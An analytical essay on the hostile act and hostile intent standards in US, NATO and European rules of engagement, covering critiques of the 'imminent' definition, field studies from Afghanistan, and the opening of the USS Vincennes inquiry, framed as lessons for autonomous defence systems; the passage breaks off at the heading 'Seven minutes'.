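# Hostile act and hostile intent in military rules of engagement, and their lessons for autonomous defence

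## What the rules say and what their terms mean

Rules of engagement (ROE) are the directives a state gives its armed forces on when, where and how they may use force. They ordinarily permit forces to shoot in self-defence. The American rules permit this in response to a hostile act, meaning an attack, or hostile intent, meaning that the commander on the spot judges that somebody is about to attack.

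Permission to act on hostile intent allows force before an attack, so the decision to use it rests on a prediction. A wrong prediction can lead to a wrongful shot at someone harmless, or to a missed attack, in which the crew holds fire and a real attacker gets through. The best-known wrongful shot came in July 1988, when the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655, an airliner that her crew had mistaken for a fighter closing to attack. Engineers and lawyers must now consider whether to give the same permission to an autonomous weapon system, which, once activated, selects and engages targets without further human intervention. The rules written for people are the obvious place to start, since rules for machines would have to borrow their terms from existing ones.

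A hypothetical case illustrates the terms. A US destroyer has stopped in international waters in peacetime. A speedboat three nautical miles away turns toward it at 30 knots and does not answer the radio. At that speed, the speedboat will reach the destroyer in six minutes.

### Who issues the rules, and how they differ from the law

The US Standing Rules of Engagement (SROE) are the default rules for all US military operations outside US territory, and for the air and sea defence of the homeland. The Secretary of Defense approves them, and the Chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the country's most senior military officer, issues them. The public version dates from 13 June 2005. The Department of Defense (2023) released a copy under the Freedom of Information Act, with most of the classified passages blacked out.

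By default, a commander may use any lawful weapon or tactic to accomplish the mission unless a higher authority has restricted it or reserved the decision. Commanders adjust this default with "supplemental measures", some of which need the Secretary's approval. A commander who tightens rules that the Secretary has approved must report the restriction up the chain of command.

Army lawyers give several reasons why a government may restrict its own forces further than the law does in *Rules of Engagement*, a chapter of their 2020 handbook. A government may put a lawful target off limits because it cares about world opinion. It may confine a unit on a training deployment to self-defence, to make plain that the unit is there to train. It may also want to avoid forcing a potential opponent into a "self-defense" response, since the opponent is looking for hostile intent too.

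The law of armed conflict is international law, made by treaty and custom, and it binds both sides whatever their governments prefer. ROE are one government's orders to its own forces, and they must stay within that law. The SROE require US forces to comply with it in any armed conflict, and to follow its "principles and spirit" in all other operations. Within those limits, ROE are a political choice. Defense News' *Hegseth, Caine lay out Iran goals* (2026) reported that in March 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth promised "No stupid rules of engagement" for the US campaign against Iran. A secretary can lift restrictions that policy added, but not those the law imposes. Because ROE can be stricter than the law of armed conflict, a sailor can disobey them without breaking that law.

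It is hard to establish whether the 2005 text is still in force. Its cover marks it as current as of June 2008. The Army's lawyers still called it the latest version in 2020, and the Department of Defense released the same text in August 2023 in response to a 2022 request. The Defense News report concerned a single operation and mentioned no change to the standing rules. No successor is publicly known, but the Pentagon limits the distribution of these instructions and could have amended the classified parts without the public knowing.

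Other states write their own rules and publish little of them. The *Sanremo Handbook on Rules of Engagement* (Cole, Drew and colleagues, 2009) provides an unofficial model. Its drafters were serving or retired officers from Britain, Canada, Australia and the United States, but it does not commit those governments. The US Army's lawyers recommend it for multinational exercises, where a staff can work through it rule by rule and see where the partners differ, such as on self-defence. US forces under multinational command may follow that command's rules for the mission if the Secretary orders it, but they keep the American right of self-defence.

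### Hostile act, hostile intent and "imminent"

Under the SROE, a hostile act is an attack or other use of force against the United States, its forces, or people and property that US authorities have designated for protection. If a man in the speedboat opens fire with a machine gun, he has committed a hostile act, and the destroyer's captain does not need to predict whether he will attack.

Hostile intent is "the threat of imminent use of force" against the same list. The captain has to apply this standard if the speedboat merely keeps coming. The definition concerns a threat rather than a state of mind, and the operative sentences of the SROE refer to "demonstrated" hostile intent, so the captain must have something to observe. But a fisherman with a dead radio and a poor sense of how warships react can behave exactly like a suicide bomber, and the SROE provide no way to tell them apart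 except the captain's judgement.

The drafters explained what counts as imminent in two sentences. Under the first, the determination rests on "all facts and circumstances known to US forces at the time", and anyone at any level may make it, from the captain to the sailor behind the machine gun. This wording protects the captain from being judged in hindsight, but it leaves open what happens when a crew is certain of something false, as the crew of Vincennes was.

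The other sentence reads, "Imminent does not necessarily mean immediate or instantaneous." The main dispute over the standard is how much latitude those words give. The same instruction defines "imminent" more strictly in its part on counterdrug operations, where it means that all available facts indicate that the drug activity, or a hostile action connected with it, is about to occur. However, that definition governs when troops may accompany the police, not when they may shoot.

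The core definitions set no required degree of certainty. If one captain thinks the speedboat is more likely than not to be carrying a bomb, and another puts the chance at one in twenty, each has to decide alone whether that amounts to hostile intent. The phrase "reasonable belief" appears elsewhere in the instruction, including the part on space operations, and a military lawyer would probably read it into the core definitions as well. But the phrase sets no numerical threshold, and two reasonable captains could reach different conclusions.

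### Force that would "preclude or impede the mission"

Under the second sentence of each definition, a hostile act also includes force used directly to "preclude or impede the mission and/or duties of ...", and hostile intent also includes the threat of force for that purpose. Both sentences expressly cover the recovery of US personnel and vital government property.

This widens the standard a good deal. Suppose the destroyer has stopped to lift a crashed US drone from the seabed, and the men in the speedboat threaten to cut the lifting cable by force. No sailor is in danger, but the threat still fits the definition if the drone counts as vital property or lifting it is part of the ship's mission. This second sentence on hostile intent also leaves out the word "imminent". Read literally, it covers a threat to obstruct the mission by force however far off the obstruction may be, though the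 drafters may not have meant that.

An appendix on recovering US property at sea describes how such a case should be handled. Any foreign use of force to disrupt the recovery of property vital to national security is a hostile act, and US forces are to counter it with proportionate measures. Before any force is used, the commander on the scene radios the foreign vessel to say who owns the property, asks it to keep its distance and, if it refuses, reports to higher authority. Much of this is closer to managing a dispute than to self-defence in the ordinary sense.

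*Rules of Engagement*, by the Army's lawyers, distinguishes force in self-defence, which restrictions on the mission cannot limit, from force to accomplish the mission, which political leaders may limit freely. It also concedes that the line between the two "is not always clear". The clause on impeding the mission is one reason. An unmanned vessel has no lives aboard to protect, so a claim that it fired in self-defence would often have to rely on this clause or on the protection of property.

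### Conduct and status

Hostile act and hostile intent both depend on conduct. Once the appropriate US authority has declared a force hostile, the basis for engagement "shifts from conduct to status", in the words of the Army's lawyers, and US units may attack the force's members without observing a hostile act or hostile intent. The declaration can cover a regular military, a paramilitary group, terrorists or even a civilian force.

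If the speedboat belonged to a declared hostile force, its course and speed would hardly matter. The destroyer could sink it as it sped away or lay at its mooring, and the captain would need to know only whose boat it was. The law of armed conflict would still apply, and it forbids attacking anyone who is surrendering or unable to fight because of wounds or sickness. Who may declare a force hostile is not public, because the SROE place the procedure in an appendix and the relevant paragraph is blank in the released copy.

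With a declared hostile force, the danger is misidentifying somebody, while with hostile intent it is misjudging what somebody will do next. The first mistake can lead to the second, because a crew that has wrongly labelled an aircraft as a fighter will read its next turn as the start of an attack.

### Four kinds of self-defence

The SROE separate self-defence according to who is under threat, and the authority to act changes with it.

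| Kind | Who or what US forces defend | Who decides | The speedboat case |
|---|---|---|---|
| National | The United States and its forces; in certain circumstances its citizens, their property and US commercial assets | Unit commanders, within limits set in a withheld appendix | The boat heads for a US-flagged tanker |
| Collective | Designated foreign forces, foreign nationals and their property | Only the President or the Secretary of Defense can authorise it | The boat heads for an allied frigate |
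| Unit | The unit and other US forces nearby | The unit commander, always | The boat heads for the destroyer |
| Individual | The service member and other US forces nearby | The service member, unless the unit commander directs otherwise | A man in the boat aims a rifle at a sailor on deck |

Unit self-defence is the strongest of these. Under the rules, commanders keep this "inherent right and obligation" whatever restrictions apply to the mission. US forces are not allowed to interpret an international agreement as limiting their right of self-defence. Individual self-defence is weaker than many people assume, because the captain can order the gunners to hold their fire until told otherwise. The Army's lawyers explain that the 2005 revision merged the definitions of unit and individual self-defence partly to make clear that the individual's right is not absolute.

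The word "obligation" puts some pressure on the captain's judgement. A captain who waits and loses the ship to a bomb has failed in a duty stated in the rules. The rules contain no equivalent duty toward the harmless fisherman when the captain is deciding whether the fisherman is a threat. His protection at that point depends on the law, the captain's own care, and the conditions that the rules attach to the response.

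### Conditions on a defensive response

In self-defence US forces may use "all necessary means available and all appropriate actions", subject to guidelines on de-escalation, necessity and proportionality.

The text begins with de-escalation. When time and circumstances permit, US forces should warn the people threatening them and give them a chance to withdraw or stop. This wording is advisory, and the Army's lawyers read it that way, saying that forces should attempt to de-escalate, "but de-escalation is not required". The part of the SROE on land operations lists steps a commander may take: warnings, a show of force, riot control agents where authorised, and non-lethal weapons. Soldiers call such a graduated series of steps escalation of force. With six minutes, the destroyer's crew can hail the boat, sound the siren and fire flares, but they have only one minute if they first notice it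 half a mile out.

Warnings also give a captain information about intent, such as when a boat turns away at the first flare. The instruction accounts for this by allowing Navy vessels in US waters to fire warning shots over the water toward an approaching craft when they have no other reasonable way to "determine the intent" of that craft without adding to the danger.

In the SROE, necessity adds nothing to the requirement of a hostile act or demonstrated hostile intent. Ordinary self-defence law treats force as necessary only if nothing short of it would have been enough. Under the SROE, necessity exists "when a hostile act occurs or when a force demonstrates hostile intent". A captain who has concluded that the speedboat shows hostile intent has therefore already satisfied necessity and has nothing further to check.

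The paragraph does set an end point for force, which it authorises only "while" the hostile conduct continues. If the speedboat turns and flees, the authority lapses, and US forces may pursue it only if the people aboard keep committing hostile acts or showing hostile intent.

The drafters knew how to write a real necessity test, because the second half of the same instruction, the Standing Rules for the Use of Force, contains one. Those rules cover routine duties inside US territory and security work on US bases. Under them, force is normally a last resort and must be the minimum necessary, and deadly force is allowed only when "all lesser means have failed or cannot reasonably be employed". A crew guarding the destroyer at her pier in Virginia would work under that test. The SROE, which would apply to the crew far from home, do not explicitly impose it, but a commander with a good legal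 adviser may well apply it anyway, given the general duty to comply with the law.

Proportionality means that a response should be enough to answer the threat decisively, but its nature, duration and scope should not go beyond what is required. The response may exceed the attacker's means and intensity, so the destroyer may use its main gun against men with rifles, but it may not go on to shell the harbour they came from. The text also distinguishes this from limiting collateral damage in offensive operations, where the law of armed conflict requires weighing the expected harm to civilians against the military advantage. Neither kind of proportionality helps decide whether the speedboat is a threat.

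### Indicators

That decision depends on indicators, the observable signs a commander treats as evidence of hostile intent. For the speedboat, they would be its course, its speed and its silence on the radio. Under the SROE, commanders are to use their best judgement and whatever information they have, including intelligence, political and military factors, and technical capabilities. A commander may therefore judge the same approach differently if the ship has been warned that morning about explosive boats.

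The parts on sea and air operations carry the same caveat: "No list of actions will, in all cases, define hostile intent". Each then lists examples, but these are almost entirely blacked out in the copy that the Department of Defense released. One fragment of the sea list is still legible, that missile-capable aircraft "may display hostile intent when", but the rest of the sentence is missing. The conditions under which aircrews may fire, or an area air defence commander may order others to fire, are missing too. The released copy therefore shows that the lists exist and are only illustrative, but not whether they include speed or radio silence, or how much weight either carries.

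Even the full lists would not amount to the standard. The SROE describe ROE in general as a tool that "can never substitute for" commanders' "sound judgment". They also call for drafting and training good enough to prevent any hesitation over whether to use force. A human captain can perhaps work under both demands. An engineer who obtained the uncensored lists and coded every item would still lack the judgement the captain is supposed to add.

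For aircraft the drafters did publish some cautions. Before using force in self-defence against something in the air, US forces are to consider:

- how hard it is to identify, by eye or electronically;
- whether civilian aircraft are present, and the special treatment that international law gives them;
- the need to give defectors safe passage;
- whether the aircraft is in distress, or its crew does not know where it is;
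- whether it is a crewed aircraft or a drone;
- whether hijackers have taken control of it, or nobody has.

US forces are also to identify any unknown aircraft near defended airspace by every means they have. These include visual checks, radio calls, comparison with filed flight plans, analysis of the aircraft's track, and electronic interrogation. In practice, electronic interrogation usually means identification friend or foe (IFF), equipment that queries an aircraft by radio and reads a coded reply. When feasible, a fighter should fly up to inspect the aircraft visually, taking care not to startle the people aboard. A ship with a few minutes' warning and no fighter overhead will have to identify the aircraft without that inspection.

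These are matters to consider, and none has a stated consequence. The presence of airliners, for example, does not formally raise the threshold for firing. The list mostly provides innocent explanations for things that would otherwise count as signs of attack. An aircraft that has strayed from its route and does not answer may have a failed radio and a lost crew. The defector is the hardest case, because he arrives in a real enemy warplane, may well stay off the radio so that his own side does not hear him, and flies straight toward the people he hopes will take him in.

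## How far "imminent" reaches in rule texts and national practice

A captain may read every indicator correctly and still not know whether an attack is close enough to justify firing. Rule texts differ on how close it must be, and most draw partly on the nineteenth-century dispute over the steamship Caroline.

In 1837, during a rebellion in Upper Canada (now Ontario), the privately owned American steamship *Caroline* was carrying men and supplies to the rebels. Canadian militia crossed into New York State, attacked the ship and sent it over Niagara Falls, and two Americans died. Guy Phillips, a Canadian naval officer, recounts the dispute in his 1993 thesis, *Rules of Engagement*. Britain called the ship piratical and the raid self-defence. Daniel Webster, the US Secretary of State, replied that Britain had to show a necessity that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and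 no moment for deliberation", and that the militia had done nothing unreasonable or excessive. Lord Ashburton later agreed for Britain that self-defence has limits of this kind, but people kept arguing about whether the raid had respected them.

Webster's formula is very strict, and he wrote it in answer to a claim he rejected. Militia who organise a raid across a border have had time to deliberate. The destroyer captain in the earlier example also has time, and for most of the speedboat's approach can hail it, sound the siren or move off. Webster's test might be met in the last minute, when warnings may no longer help.

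The United Nations Charter made the position less clear. Article 51 preserves the "inherent right" of self-defence "if an armed attack occurs". On a narrow reading, a state may not use force until it is attacked. Phillips reports that most commentators reject this reading, because the right that the Charter preserved already included some anticipatory self-defence. He also cites Professor Schachter's practical argument that states facing an imminent attack will defend themselves whatever the law is. Schachter therefore thinks it better to hold them to a requirement of necessity than to adopt a looser principle that an aggressor could use as a pretext.

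All of this concerns what one state may do to another. Rules of engagement apply the same terms to a ship, a platoon or a single sentry, and some of the sharpest criticism of the American rules is about extending them this way.

### Where the 2005 sentence came from

NATO's definition of "imminent" stays close to Webster's wording. *Tackling Tough Calls* (2016), a study by the Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic of how US forces judged hostile intent in Afghanistan and Iraq, reports that NATO's rules define the word as "manifest, instant and overwhelming". The definition did not restrain American soldiers acting in self-defence, even under NATO command, because the alliance's rules in Afghanistan left self-defence to each contributing nation and the Americans applied their own standard.

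Outsiders can only partly reconstruct the earlier American standard. When Phillips wrote in 1993, the US government kept its definitions of hostile act and hostile intent secret. The clinic draws heavily on a 2013 article by Major Eric Montalvo, a Marine Corps lawyer, who found that four pre-2005 versions of the standing rules lacked the sentence saying that imminent need not mean "immediate or instantaneous". He argues that without that sentence, commanders and soldiers had to give the word its ordinary meaning. He connects the change to President George W. Bush, whose administration had by then extended anticipatory self-defence as national policy.

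The wording is older than that policy, however. The clinic found it, almost word for word, in May 2000 rules for troops supporting the police against drug trafficking inside the United States. Under those rules, a person could pose an imminent danger without pointing a weapon at that moment. One example was someone who had a weapon, or was trying to get one, in circumstances that showed an intention to use it. The other was someone without a deadly weapon who was able to kill or seriously injure and was showing an intention to do so.

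The 2005 instruction gave troops on operations abroad the sentence without the explanation. The half covering duties at home and on bases kept a shortened explanation, under which people may count as an imminent threat if they are capable of inflicting death or serious harm and demonstrate the intent to do so. The drafters gave no reason for the difference. Bush's policy may explain why the sentence was added to the SROE, but it had already been written, with accompanying guidance, for troops pursuing smugglers.

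The Sanremo handbook also requires both capability and intention for hostile intent, and it has no equivalent of the "immediate or instantaneous" sentence. Requiring both is better than relying on judgement alone, because the captain must consider what the speedboat could do as well as what it seems to be doing. The requirement helps less when ordinary objects can hide a weapon. Almost any speedboat could carry explosives, and if that is enough for capability, the decision depends entirely on intention. The two conditions also set no time limit.

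### The same words in European rules

*When Looks Could Kill* (Gaston, 2017) compared French, German and British practice in Afghanistan with that of the United States. It found that the three European countries, by contrast, base a soldier's self-defence on the criminal law that applies to any citizen. French law requires a response that is necessary, immediate and strictly proportionate, and French military lawyers take "immediate" to mean at practically the same time as the attack. German law requires an immediate, unlawful attack. A British soldier may strike first, but only against an attack that is under way or about to begin, and a court would ask whether the soldier honestly believed that force was necessary.

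These states also use the terms hostile act and hostile intent, but with a different meaning. In the American rules hostile intent triggers self-defence, while in the European rules it covers threats too distant or indirect to trigger self-defence. For example, according to a training presentation for British troops in Afghanistan, rule 421 allowed them to attack anyone demonstrating hostile intent "not constituting an imminent attack". Rule 422 did the same for hostile acts short of an actual attack, such as laying mines on a route that friendly forces were likely to take.

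The Europeans treat shooting on hostile intent as offensive force, used under authority that a government grants for a particular mission and can withdraw. An American soldier's authority to do so is part of self-defence and applies on every mission. An American and a British officer could agree that a man on a hillside is showing hostile intent, and the British officer might still have to ask headquarters for permission to fire.

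### The case for a longer reach

The argument for the American wording starts from the fact that some enemies hide their preparations. John Brennan, then President Obama's counterterrorism adviser, argued in a 2011 speech that Gaston quotes that al-Qaeda did not wear uniforms, carry its arms openly or mass troops at a border, so the traditional evidence of an imminent attack would never appear. Brennan was talking about strikes ordered by a state, but soldiers on patrol had the same problem. A senior military lawyer told Gaston that in 2002 he was looking for "a guy with a weapon". Later he also had to consider a man with a phone who might be directing mortar fire, or a car at the gate that might hold either a bomb or a family.

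Buried bombs make the strongest case for reading "imminent" broadly. Suppose a man buries one on Monday and it kills a patrol on Thursday. Nobody is in immediate danger on Monday, and by Thursday he has gone home. If self-defence requires the attack to be immediate, soldiers may never be allowed to shoot him in self-defence. Supporters of a broad standard would therefore care more about whether this is the last chance to stop the attack than about how soon it will come. An American lawyer described men carrying what looked like weapons across an uninhabited part of the Afghan-Pakistani border, with no US troops nearby, and thought some commanders would fire on that basis.

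Some European soldiers wanted the same latitude. A German commander had intelligence that somebody was going to plant a bomb at a choke point on a road his troops often used, and he wanted a sniper waiting. His lawyer refused to authorise the shot in advance, because the man might turn out to be a farmer digging. A British soldier told Gaston that narrow rules meant "a much higher risk of guys going home in bodybags". Civilians can suffer from narrow rules too. A human rights investigator said that armed gangs in the Central African Republic in 2013 and 2014 taunted French troops whose rules left them almost no way to intervene against atrocities.

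The trouble with the last-chance argument is that the soldier has to know that the object is a bomb, that the man means to use it, and that nobody can arrest him or clear the road before Thursday. The further from the attack the soldier acts, the more ways he can be wrong. The German lawyer's objection about the farmer was reasonable, and the commander's intelligence did not fully resolve it.

### What the critics object to

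The Harvard Law School International Human Rights Clinic makes two complaints about the 2005 wording, one of which is that it leaves too much to the individual. The drafters told troops to consider all the facts but did not say which ones matter or how much. Soldiers and lawyers told the clinic much the same. "You know it when you see it," said a Marine lawyer. Brigadier General Richard Gross, then the senior lawyer to the Joint Chiefs of Staff, said that hostile intent is "going to look different to everybody".

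The other complaint is that the standard has no outer limit in time. The drafters explained only what "imminent" does not necessarily mean. An Army lawyer who had served in both wars told the clinic that, read literally, the American definition "almost goes to infinity". In its 2012 handbook on preventing civilian casualties, the Army tried to soften this by telling soldiers to shoot at an immediate threat if they had no alternative, but to pause over one that was only imminent and consider whether they *should* shoot. The clinic welcomed the pause but pointed out that the handbook still set no limit on how far in the future an imminent threat could be.

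Montalvo also explains how a loose time limit leads to shooting the wrong people. Hostile intent is supposed to depend on conduct. But if the attack can be far in the future, there may be little conduct to observe, and soldiers start to judge by appearance and by what they think they know about the local population. They end up targeting people by status when nobody has declared those people hostile. Montalvo favours returning to the position before 2005. Several experts the clinic interviewed preferred NATO's definition.

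Either change would shorten the time horizon but do little about subjectivity, because a threat that is "manifest" to a frightened sentry may not be manifest to anyone else. The capability-and-intention test specifies what the sentry should look for but leaves the timing open. A machine would need both a time limit and criteria for recognising a threat. An engineer cannot program "not necessarily immediate" without choosing a number of seconds, minutes or days, and that choice would settle a dispute that the drafters left to each captain.

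The clinic's evidence that the wording caused deaths is weaker than its reading of the text. The clinic could show that many Afghan civilians died in the kinds of operation that often depend on judging hostile intent, but there was no public count of mistaken judgements. Practice also changed while the wording stayed the same. A US military lawyer told Gaston in 2012 that when he first saw people digging beside a road at night, perhaps a third of soldiers would have called it hostile. By the time of the interview, he said, nobody did, because they had learned more about local life. Farmers in Iraq, for instance, dug at night to avoid the heat. This suggests that local knowledge mattered a great deal, though a tighter definition might have protected some farmers while the soldiers were learning.

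### Is it self-defence at all?

Other critics think the real fault in the SROE is that they apply one self-defence standard to very different situations, and that arguing over the length of "imminent" misses this. *Should the Best Offense Ever Be a Good Defense?* (Corn, 2016) traces that standard to the Cold War, when it was meant to guide naval forces on defending the nation and took its principles from the law on when a state may resort to force. Corn, an Army colonel and at the time the senior lawyer at US Cyber Command, argues that those principles do not fit individuals and small units. As the US government widened its view of when the country could strike first, platoons also gained wider permission to do so.

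He gives the example of an infantry platoon guarding a food distribution point after a disaster. If armed bandits try to steal the food, the platoon may have to shoot, but nobody would think the United States was under attack. Corn accepts, however, that it is reasonable to treat an attack on a Navy ship as an attack on the nation, given the nature of a warship and the force needed to harm one. His criticism therefore applies much more strongly to checkpoints in Iraq than to the destroyer and the speedboat.

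Corn thinks the phrase "inherent right", which the drafters took from the UN Charter, has caused further confusion by leading many in the armed forces to believe that each soldier has a natural right of self-preservation that prevails over orders. His example is First Lieutenant Michael Behenna, who took a detainee to a remote part of the Iraqi desert, held a pistol to his head in an unauthorised interrogation and shot him dead. Behenna claimed that the man had thrown a piece of concrete and lunged for the gun. A court martial convicted him in 2009, and an appeal court held that he had lost any right of self-defence by unlawfully assaulting the detainee. Thirty-seven retired generals and admirals then asked the Supreme Court to take the case, arguing that nobody in a combat zone should automatically forfeit the right because his conduct was unauthorised. Corn thinks they learned this mistake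 from years of working under the SROE. He argues that soldiers act as agents of the state, so their defensive force should follow the domestic and human rights law that governs other officials who use force.

In *Understanding Self-Defense and the Law of Armed Conflict* (2021), published by the Lieber Institute at West Point, two serving military lawyers, John Cherry and Michael Rizzotti, share much of this diagnosis but propose a different remedy. They note that the law of armed conflict says almost nothing about individual self-defence. In war, soldiers may attack enemy fighters because of their status, but may attack civilians only while they take a direct part in hostilities. When a car speeds toward a checkpoint in a war zone, the lawful reason to shoot is that the driver appears to be taking a direct part in hostilities. Some military lawyers had called it self-defence when the example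 came up at a conference.

Whom soldiers may shoot depends on whether they are acting in self-defence or targeting someone who is taking a direct part in hostilities. Suppose a man has fired at a patrol and is now walking away. On Cherry and Rizzotti's account, self-defence no longer permits the soldiers to shoot him, but he may still be taking a direct part in hostilities, especially if he is likely to attack again. They fear that soldiers trained on self-defence will hesitate to engage lawful targets, above all in a war against a major power. As evidence of this training, they cite a 2007 card issued to more than 150,000 US personnel in Iraq. The card allowed troops to engage people who committed hostile acts or showed hostile intent, but it omitted declared hostile forces and civilians who join the fighting.

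This would make the law clearer but the prediction no easier. An American commander told Gaston of soldiers who shot at a speeding car and found that it was taking a pregnant woman to hospital. If the soldiers had been judging direct participation instead, they would have inferred the same purpose from the car's speed. Cherry and Rizzotti accept that an honest and reasonable mistake of this kind would not break the law of armed conflict. Their proposal also applies only in armed conflict, and they concede that the hostile intent rule may be useful outside it. The destroyer meets the speedboat outside armed conflict, where mistaking an airliner for an attacker, as the Vincennes did, is also hardest to excuse.

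### What soldiers could do under each standard

Gaston's study is the best public evidence of how these definitions worked in the field. It draws on more than 75 interviews with soldiers, military lawyers and outside observers. The Harvard clinic led the first round in 2012, so its evidence overlaps with the clinic's own report. Gaston carried out the second round between 2014 and 2016. Most interviewees explained whether they could have fired in each of five situations. The table shows the general pattern of their answers.

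| Situation | United States | France | Germany, from mid-2009 | Britain, hostile intent rules available | Britain, self-defence only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A man seems about to fire | Yes | Most would wait for his shot | Yes | Yes | Generally no |
| He fires, then drops his weapon | Yes | No, unless he is manoeuvring | About half thought so | Doubtful once he is unarmed | No |
| He is carrying a mortar | Once he sets it up or the setting shows a threat | No | Doubtful, as he might be Afghan police | Often, if the threat was clear | No |
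| He is digging by a road | Yes, with some evidence of a bomb | Only on a commander's order | In theory, but rarely sure enough | Yes, if sure it was a bomb | No |
| He is watching troops and talking on a phone | Most thought so, given other signs | Not without authority for offensive force | No | Yes, if he seemed to be aiding an attack | No |

The two British columns are the most informative because British self-defence law did not change between them. In July 2007 the government put its forces in Afghanistan on rules designed for peacekeeping. Hostile intent then became hard to use as grounds for firing, except briefly in 2009, when commanders made it a standing authority for some operations. Soldiers who served before the change described a practice close to the American one. Those who served later could not fire in any of the five situations. A country's legal definition of "imminent"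 therefore mattered less than whether its soldiers also had a wider permission to fire.

The comparison between countries is harder to interpret, because American units often fought in more violent areas and served tours of 12 to 18 months, against four to six for many allies. They also had better equipment for eavesdropping and live translation, so they could sometimes check whether the man on the phone was directing an attack. Danish and Dutch officers said similar equipment was one reason their own troops could act on hostile intent with more confidence. Gaston acknowledges that much of the evidence is anecdotal.

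Interviewees described in detail how narrow standards delayed or prevented troops from acting against threats. A British patrol watched three men walk past with a rifle, a radio and a mortar and asked to engage, but was refused even though other British troops were exposed on the ground. A lawyer with British forces in Helmand in 2008 recalled that a request to use the hostile intent rule typically took days of observation and a lot of paperwork. Headquarters rarely approved these requests, and many units stopped making them. In late 2011 another patrol was pinned down by fire from a compound that might have held civilians. It got permission to shoot only after a helicopter had sent back video. German soldiers on high ground saw armed Taliban moving into firing positions, but could not fire because the danger was not yet imminent.

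French troops had faced this problem earlier. In Kosovo, they could not use force in self-defence against a violent and partly armed crowd because no single attacker stood out. In Ivory Coast, armed bandits at illegal roadblocks showed their weapons without aiming them. Orders to shoot would not necessarily have protected a French soldier from a murder charge at home.

Governments and soldiers found ways around these limits. France amended its Defence Code in 2005 to protect soldiers abroad from prosecution if their acts were necessary for the mission, within their rules of engagement and consistent with international law. Germany gave its forces wider rules in July 2009 and formally recognised in February 2010 that it was in an armed conflict. Soldiers tried warning shots, arrests and calls to the Afghan police. Some took fewer risks. French units patrolled less often, or only with full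 air cover, and a British soldier who served in 2012 said his unit "didn't even go out on patrol". This kept soldiers safer but gave Afghans less of the protection the troops had come to provide.

The worst workaround was to claim self-defence falsely. In September 2009 a German commander at Kunduz, Colonel Klein, ordered an air strike on two hijacked fuel tankers that were stuck in mud, where local people had gathered to collect the fuel. NATO's commander had recently restricted air strikes except in self-defence. Klein declared "Troops in Contact", the designation for soldiers under immediate threat. The bombs killed an estimated 100 to 150 people, mostly civilians. A senior officer who served there soon afterwards told Gaston that the declaration was the only way Klein could have got the aircraft. A French lawyer said that in other contingents the phrase had become "the magic word" for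 air support.

Kunduz suggests that a stricter definition may not be enough. When rules restrict offensive force, soldiers can get round them by invoking self-defence, and the tighter the restriction, the more tempting this becomes. They may also expect fewer questions afterwards, because investigators are reluctant to second-guess someone who says he feared for his life.

### Stretching from above

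Governments can also stretch the standard. In March 2016 a US air strike on a training camp in Somalia killed an estimated 150 alleged fighters of the armed group al-Shabaab. The US government justified it as defending American troops and their African Union partners against an attack the fighters were planning. In June 2017 US aircraft shot down an armed Iranian drone and a Syrian fighter jet in Syria, again partly on the grounds of hostile intent or defence of US trainers and local allies. Such claims are possible under unit self-defence because it can extend to designated partner forces, and an aircraft can defend anyone across a wide area. Gaston concludes that self-defence is no longer a narrow last resort.

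The Gulf in 2026 is a newer case, but the statements from it concern different kinds of authority. When Defense Secretary Hegseth dismissed "stupid" rules in March, he was talking about an open campaign against Iran, in which forces declared hostile can be attacked whether or not they pose an imminent threat. His remark could still affect practice elsewhere. Gaston found that training, stress and a commander's attitude matter more where the legal standard is loose, so a captain who has heard the secretary mock restraint may read the 2005 sentence more permissively.

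The April order to fire on boats laying mines would fit within self-defence with little stretching, even in peacetime. Phillips describes a close precedent. In September 1987, during the Iran-Iraq War, a US Navy helicopter saw the Iranian vessel Iran Ajr laying mines at night in international shipping lanes. US forces fired on the vessel until it stopped, then boarded it and later sank it. The United States was not at war with Iran and relied on self-defence. A mine in a shipping lane can sink the next ship that comes along, so a crew laying one has gone well beyond a threat. French guidance lists the mining of sea routes as a hostile act. It is harder to justify firing in self-defence on a boat that is only carrying mines, because that requires predicting that the crew will lay them, or on one that has finished and is heading home, because the danger then lies in the mines already in the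 water.

The statements in May that commanders could "anticipate and preempt" go further, at least in their wording. Webster's formula allows some anticipation, but "preempt" suggests striking earlier, while the other side is still preparing, and the phrase contains no more of a time limit than the 2005 sentence. Its reach depends on the legal setting. It adds little in open war against a declared hostile force. In a blockade, warships may stop vessels that try to break through and use force against those that resist after a warning, and that authority does not depend on hostile intent either. But if a boat is neither part of a declared hostile force nor breaking a blockade, "anticipate and preempt" would have to rest on self-defence alone, and it could permit a captain to fire on a speedboat well before the last six minutes.

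Outsiders will often be unable to tell which authority a captain used, because the same boat could be a lawful target under a wartime permission in the morning and, after a ceasefire, only on another basis in the afternoon. A human crew can at least ask its headquarters what has changed, whereas an autonomous weapon would keep applying the wartime permission until somebody changed it.

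## The inquiry into USS Vincennes and Iran Air Flight 655

By July 1988, US captains in the Persian Gulf had wide permission to fire first. Iran and Iraq were at war, both were attacking merchant ships, and the US Navy had been escorting Kuwaiti tankers since the previous year. After an Iraqi aircraft mistakenly attacked the frigate USS Stark in May 1987, the Pentagon revised the rules of engagement to stress that commanders did not have to wait to be shot at. The regional command wrote in its orders, "We do not want, nor intend, to absorb a first attack."

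Captain Will Rogers of USS Vincennes used that permission to fire on an airliner on 3 July. Rear Admiral William Fogarty led the inquiry, and his findings make up most of the U.S. Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988). They are unusually good evidence about a judgement of hostile intent because his team had both the crew's testimony and the ship's computer tapes, which logged the aircraft second by second.

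### The gunboat fight

Vincennes was a cruiser built around Aegis, a system of radar, computers and missiles that can track many targets at once. It had deployed on short notice, so it missed two of the usual preparatory exercises before reaching the Gulf in May. The ship had never been in combat.

At about 6:30 that morning, the crew of the frigate USS Elmer Montgomery saw Iranian gunboats approaching a Pakistani merchant ship, and soon counted 13. A superior sent Vincennes north to investigate. Its helicopter went ahead to watch the boats, and at 9:15 the helicopter's crew reported that one group had fired on them. They had seen flashes, and puffs of smoke about 100 yards away.

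Rogers took both warships toward the boats at high speed. He testified that he had been ready to break off until the boats began to approach. Two of them turned toward the American ships, and he read this as hostile intent. The admiral commanding the task force asked him to check that the boats were not leaving, then gave permission to engage. Both ships opened fire at 9:43.

### Seven minutes

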